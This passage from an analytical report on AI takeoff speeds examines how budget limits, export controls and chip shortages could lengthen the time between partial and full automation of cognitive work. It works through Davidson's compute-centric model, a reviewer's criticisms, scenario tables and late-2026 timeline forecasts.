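The Chinese case may also understate the effect of a cap because some chips have evaded the controls. By SemiAnalysis's figures, smuggled chips alone may have supplied more computing power than Huawei's main AI chip. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that controls affect individual training runs less than a whole AI industry. A developer with few chips can still gather enough to train one good model, but it will have fewer left for running experiments and serving customers.

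Some of Chinese developers' lag is due to smaller budgets rather than export controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Even without export controls, Chinese developers would probably have less compute than American ones.

Looser controls could still greatly increase China's chip supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in a single year would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

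## How the limits change the time needed to cross the gap

A limit on budgets or chips slows developers as they cross the difficulty gap. The length of the delay depends on when the limit takes effect and on whether algorithms keep improving without more compute.

### Davidson's toy model

In a summary published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson starts with a simplified case in which people invest heavily in AI after the wake-up but the AI systems do no useful work. Effective compute in the largest training run then grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year until the run's share of the world's compute reaches its ceiling, and by about 0.4 OOMs a year after that.

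The rising share accounts for the difference of 0.3. The remaining growth comes from more chips (a continuous 22% a year), better algorithms (31%) and better chips (about 23% at first). These three rates add up to 76%, or 0.33 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Chips improve faster as research spending builds up, so 0.4 OOMs a year is a reasonable average for the whole crossing.

Call the gap *G* and the room left for the share to grow *R*, both in OOMs. Then

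crossing time = *G* / 0.7, if the run crosses the gap before the room runs out

crossing time = (*G* − *R*) / 0.4, if the room runs out first

The first line applies when the gap is less than about 2.3 times the room. The second line holds because the rising share supplies *R* of the OOMs, and everything else has to supply the rest at 0.4 OOMs a year. How quickly the share rises doesn't affect the total time, as long as it reaches its ceiling before the gap is crossed.

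| Room for the share to grow | 2-OOM gap | 4-OOM gap | 6-OOM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 1 OOM | 2.9 years | 7.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 2 OOMs | 2.9 years | 5.7 years | 10 years |
| Unlimited | 2.9 years | 5.7 years | 8.6 years |

Davidson's best guess is the 4-OOM gap with 1 OOM of room, and he rounds the crossing time to 8 years. The ceiling on the share adds nearly two years to that time. It adds no time for a 2-OOM gap, because the training run crosses that gap before it reaches the ceiling.

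The largest training run at the end of 2026 was probably 1 to 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) below the ceiling. Under Davidson's other assumptions, crossing a 4-OOM gap starting then would take 5.7 to 7.5 years.

Chip production matters about as much. If the number of chips grew 10% a year, the low end of Davidson's range, his best guess for the time needed to cross the gap would rise from 7.5 years to 8.6. At 40%, the high end, it would fall to 6.3 years.

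In Cotra's Bio Anchors, a budget limit adds more time because everything else grows slowly too. The *Takeoff speeds report* calculates that crossing a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) would take 11 years at her initial speed of 0.36 OOMs a year, and 15 years at 0.26 OOMs a year, the speed after spending on the largest training run reaches her cap. The full four-year delay applies only if spending has already reached the cap when the crossing starts.

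### When AI helps with the research

By the start of the crossing, AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, some of them in AI research and chip design. Davidson's full model adds this help. If AI takes over half of the tasks in some kind of work, people can concentrate on the other half, so output at least doubles. It can rise further because AI can do far more of the automated tasks than people did, although the tasks left to people eventually hold it back. If AI does a fraction *x* of the tasks,

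smallest gain in output = 1 / (1 − *x*)

largest gain in output = 1 / (1 − *x*)³

The exponent of 3 reflects Davidson's best guess about how well a surplus of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Output rises by a factor of 1.25 to 2 when AI does 20% of the tasks, and by a factor of 4 to 64 when it does 75%.

A rough calculation shows the effect on the crossing time. If the fraction of tasks that AI cannot do falls from 0.8 to zero at a constant speed of 1, the crossing takes 0.8 units of time. If the speed is instead 1 divided by the fraction remaining, it reaches 2 when half of the tasks remain and 4 when a quarter remain. The crossing then takes 0.8² / 2, or 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times shorter.

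Davidson's simulations gave nearly the same ratio. With his best-guess inputs, the crossing took about 12 years without help from AI and about 5 with it. The 12 years exceed the toy model's 8 because the full model includes more obstacles, such as the delay between designing a better chip and manufacturing it.

He then ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. The median crossing took 2.9 years, while a tenth took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5. The median is below 5 years partly because the median gap in these runs was smaller than 4 OOMs. The runs also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years, presumably from another version of the model.

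Crossings of less than a year came mainly from simulations that combined a small gap with a lot of room for training's share of the world's computing to grow. These two conditions tend to occur together because, if full automation needs relatively little compute, the gap cannot be very wide and the crossing starts while training runs still use a tiny part of the world's computing. When Davidson lowered the median requirement for full automation to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median crossing took only 1.7 years.

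He also ranked the inputs by how much they changed the crossing time. The compute needed for full automation came first and the size of the gap second. Most of the other five on his list concern how research responds to more effort or to automation. The list includes neither the growth of chip production nor the budget ceiling. His comparison with Bio Anchors also found a smaller effect from spending. Help from AI brings full automation forward by about six years, while faster growth in spending on training runs brings it forward by about two.

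Davidson's talk *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* gives a simpler version of the same result, in which spending slows during the crossing but AI's help with research more than makes up for this.

| Source of growth, OOMs a year | Decade before 2023 | During the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cheaper compute | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Better algorithms | 0.4 | 0.8 |
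| Total | 1.0 | 1.3 |

At 1.3 OOMs a year, crossing the talk's median gap of 3.5 OOMs takes 2.7 years. If spending had kept growing at 0.5 OOMs a year, it would take 2.3 years, so the limits on budgets and chips add about four months. Even if spending stopped growing, the crossing would take only 3.5 years.

These small delays depend on the second-to-last row, where Davidson assumes that the rate of algorithmic progress doubles just as spending slows. That is possible only if researchers can do without much of the extra compute they would otherwise have had. If algorithms and chips instead kept improving at their old rates, total growth would be 0.8 OOMs a year and the crossing would take 4.4 years.

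### Criticisms of the model

Davidson's own median estimate for the time needed to cross the gap is 3 years, the same as his model's, but his range is wider, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20. He gives about a 6% chance to a large sudden jump in AI's abilities, which could take AI across even a wide gap very quickly. He also expects delays that the model leaves out, such as those from gathering training data, putting AI to work in research and moving people to new jobs.

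In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer he asked for comments was more doubtful, comparing the project to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer adds that such a forecast is still useful as something to argue with and check against events, but that its basic equations could be completely wrong.

The reviewer's most serious objection concerns the size of the gap. Some of Davidson's evidence comes from a single field, such as how much more compute it takes to get from an average Go player's level to a champion's. Such evidence is a poor guide to the difference between the easiest and hardest jobs in the economy. The comparisons with human and animal brains give only a minimum for the gap, because they ignore how uneven AI's abilities are. Davidson averages these minimums with his other estimates, whereas the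 reviewer would rely on the highest of them. This would widen the gap, and in the toy model each extra OOM adds 2.5 years once the share has reached its ceiling.

The reviewer also disputes the assumption that hardware and software gains simply multiply, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Going from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would make that advantage about 150 times larger, so the reviewer concludes that Davidson underestimates algorithmic progress. But by the same formula, each OOM of compute that developers lost to a limit would reduce their progress by 1.18 OOMs, measured in LSTM-equivalent compute.

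Developers might get around a limit on training by letting a finished model think for longer. Davidson estimates that this could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, and possibly more. The version of his forecasting model that the reviewer examined left this option out, and the reviewer urged him to include it. In the published summary, Davidson lists it as one reason his model forecasts full automation earlier than Bio Anchors does, and including it brings his best-guess date forward by about five years. Longer thinking would help a developer that could not assemble enough chips for one very large training run but had plenty for running finished models. It would help less in a general chip shortage, because longer thinking also needs chips.

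Davidson's model also omits the time that organisations need to adopt new technology. Davidson allows for this by assuming a smaller gap. The reviewer doubts that this has the same effect as modelling the delay, because progress can keep accelerating without limit only if the delay between inventing a method and using it shrinks towards zero.

The reviewer also asked for tests against the past, such as starting the model in 2012 and comparing its output with what happened over the next ten years. Events since 2023 allow a partial test of the inputs. Spending on training runs and production of AI chips have both grown much faster than Davidson expected, so the limits have so far been looser than his figures imply.

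The reviewer thought a new algorithmic trick could bring full automation within the decade, in which case AI would cross the gap much faster than the model suggests. If no such trick appeared and the model was broadly right, the reviewer expected a slower crossing than Davidson did, because of the wider gap.

### An illustration with 2026 growth rates

The effect of a limit is easier to see with growth rates closer to those of 2026. Suppose training compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows by 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 OOMs a year, and a 4-OOM gap takes 3.7 years to cross. These growth rates are round numbers for illustration, not a forecast.

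If world spending on AI chips stops growing when the crossing starts, and the largest run keeps the same share of the world's compute, the run grows only as fast as the compute stock. The stock's growth slows, as in the earlier example of a flat budget. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, the crossing takes 6.1 years.

Whitfill and colleagues argue that algorithmic progress would slow down too, because developers need compute for experiments. In the strongest version of this argument, the growth of algorithmic efficiency falls in proportion to the growth of compute, and crossing the gap takes 15.6 years.

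| What happens after spending stops growing | 2-OOM gap | 4-OOM gap | 6-OOM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as before | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | 4.3 years |
| Algorithms improve as fast as before | 2.9 years | 6.1 years | 9.4 years |
| Algorithms slow half as much as in the last row | 3.8 years | 8.6 years | 13.5 years |
| Algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 6.3 years | 15.6 years | 25 years |
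| *For comparison: spending keeps growing* | *1.9 years* | *3.7 years* | *5.6 years* |

For the 4-OOM gap, the loss of compute alone adds 2.4 years. The resulting slowdown in algorithmic progress, which depends on compute, can add another 9.5 years, about four times as much.

The first row shows the opposite possibility. It assumes algorithms improve 2.5 times faster, the lower end of Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times for the recent speedup at Anthropic. If AI could sustain that rate without more compute, crossing the gap would take less time than with no limit and no help from AI. Nobody yet knows whether this is possible.

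The threefold annual rate of algorithmic progress may be too low. Epoch AI's best guess for 2026, which includes gains from better training data, is tenfold a year. At that rate, the crossing takes 2.5 years if spending keeps growing and 3.3 if it stops growing, so the direct effect of the limit shrinks to less than a year. But the crossing would still take 9.4 years if algorithmic progress depends on compute and slows in proportion to compute growth.

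A chip shortage would probably delay crossing the gap less than frozen budgets would, because factories would keep expanding. Once AI chips can no longer take factory capacity from other products, the computing power produced might grow 1.6-fold to twofold a year. If training compute grew at that rate from the start, crossing the gap would take 5 to 6 years if algorithmic progress were unaffected, and 7 to 11 years if it slowed in proportion.

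A developer could shorten any of these crossings by raising its largest run's share of the world's compute. If spending is flat and algorithmic progress is unaffected, raising that share tenfold cuts the time from 6.1 years to 4.5. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, the same increase cuts it from 15.6 years to 10.8. The increase saves more time when other progress is slow, which gives developers a stronger reason to concentrate their chips in a few very large runs. The calculation assumes that doing so would not take chips away from experiments.

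A limit also adds less time if it takes effect later. If it takes effect two years into the crossing, the developer has already covered more than half of a 4-OOM gap. The whole crossing then takes 4.6 years if algorithmic progress is unaffected and 7.6 years if it slows in proportion, instead of 6.1 and 15.6 years.

### A single buyer and a small gap

The limits do little to prevent a very fast crossing if the gap is small and one developer can suddenly use far more of the world's chips. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson imagines a large buyer making a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output and using those chips for a training run 100 times larger than any before it. A run of that size would cross a 2-OOM gap in one step.

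If production grew 2.5-fold in 2026, factories made roughly 33 million H100-equivalents that year. A buyer that took three-fifths of them would have 20 million. At the efficiency estimated for Grok 4, these could perform about 6.4×10²⁸ FLOP in three and a half months, 130 times as much as training Grok 4 took. If the largest training runs kept to their trend after Grok 4, the increase would be only about 13-fold, or 1.1 OOMs.

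The purchase would be extremely hard to arrange. The system would cost about $440 billion, twice Amazon's planned capital expenditure for 2026, at the cost per H100-equivalent that Nesov's estimate implies for OpenAI's site in Abilene. Outbidding other buyers would raise the price further. The servers would need about 15 gigawatts, half the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the start of 2026. Engineers would also have to make one training run work across many sites. A government or several large companies together might manage all this, but a single company probably could not do it within a year.

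Davidson gives several reasons why such a fast crossing would be dangerous. Researchers would have little time to study AI systems similar to those that might cause a catastrophe. Governments and the public would see fewer warning signs before the most capable systems arrived. Progress would also have less time to spread, so one developer could gain a decisive lead over all others. In the single-buyer case, the lead would be even larger because the buyer's rivals would have to do without most of that year's chips.

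One way to rule out a sudden jump is to use up the share's room to grow while AI is still weak. To see the trade-off in the toy model, suppose that AI able to do a fifth of tasks is 2 OOMs away, that full automation is 2 OOMs beyond that, and that the share can grow by 1 OOM.

| When developers raise the share | Years until AI can do a fifth of tasks | Years until full automation | Crossing time |
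|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 2.9 | 7.5 | 4.6 years |
| Only once AI can do a fifth of tasks | 5.0 | 7.9 | 2.9 years |

Raising the share early makes the crossing more than a year and a half longer, almost entirely because the weaker AI arrives two years sooner. Full automation comes no later. The toy model also ignores the research that the weaker AI could do, which would probably bring full automation forward. Davidson adds that scaling up early might draw the attention of investors and governments many years sooner, leaving less time for safety research and other preparations.

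Budget limits could make a sudden jump in training compute more likely. If developers' budgets stopped growing while other buyers kept adding chips, developers' share of the world's compute would fall, leaving more room to scale up. If the largest training run stayed the same size for two years while the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, that room would grow by 0.8 OOMs. A developer that then found a rich backer could scale up much faster than before. A chip shortage does not have this effect, because it also holds back the world's compute.

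### Whether the crossing will end before the limits take effect

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project now think AI might reach the end of the crossing before the slower limits apply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, a milestone close to the end of Davidson's crossing. They all also expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

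Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecasts had been later, and growth in compute was one reason. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that pace, the scenario's rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside AI's help with research, they expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it further.

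The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their dates only slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The large change in November came mainly from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's help alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

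| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

Most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they are not independent. They also extend trends from a time when Anthropic's compute was growing about fourfold a year. If compute growth slowed sharply, the estimated dates would therefore be too early. The risk over a single year is modest, because data centres take one to two years to build and developers have already started on much of the capacity due in 2027.

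On the trends described earlier, most of the limits would apply later than that.

| Limit | When it might apply |
|---|---|
| Shortage of memory and other chip components | already in 2026, and through 2027 |
| Budgets, if AI revenue disappoints (Nesov) | 2028 |
| AI chips use half of the world's advanced wafers | 2028, if their use doubles every year |
| The largest run uses a tenth of the world's compute | early 2030 |
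| Training budgets reach Cotra's ceiling | late 2030 |
| Training budgets reach Davidson's ceiling | early 2032 |

If AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028, only the component shortage will have had time to matter, and developers have so far expanded quickly despite it. If it can't by then, the limits could begin to reinforce one another, because budgets and wafers might both slow compute growth in 2028 and each year of delay would bring the next limit closer.

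At 1.7 OOMs a year, the central estimate for 2026, effective compute in the largest runs would grow by about 1.8 OOMs between early December 2026 and the end of 2027. For AI to cross the gap by then, as the November forecast implies, it would have to be more than halfway across already, the gap would have to be narrower than the 4 OOMs Davidson estimated, or progress would have to speed up much more. Lifland and colleagues expect progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the research.
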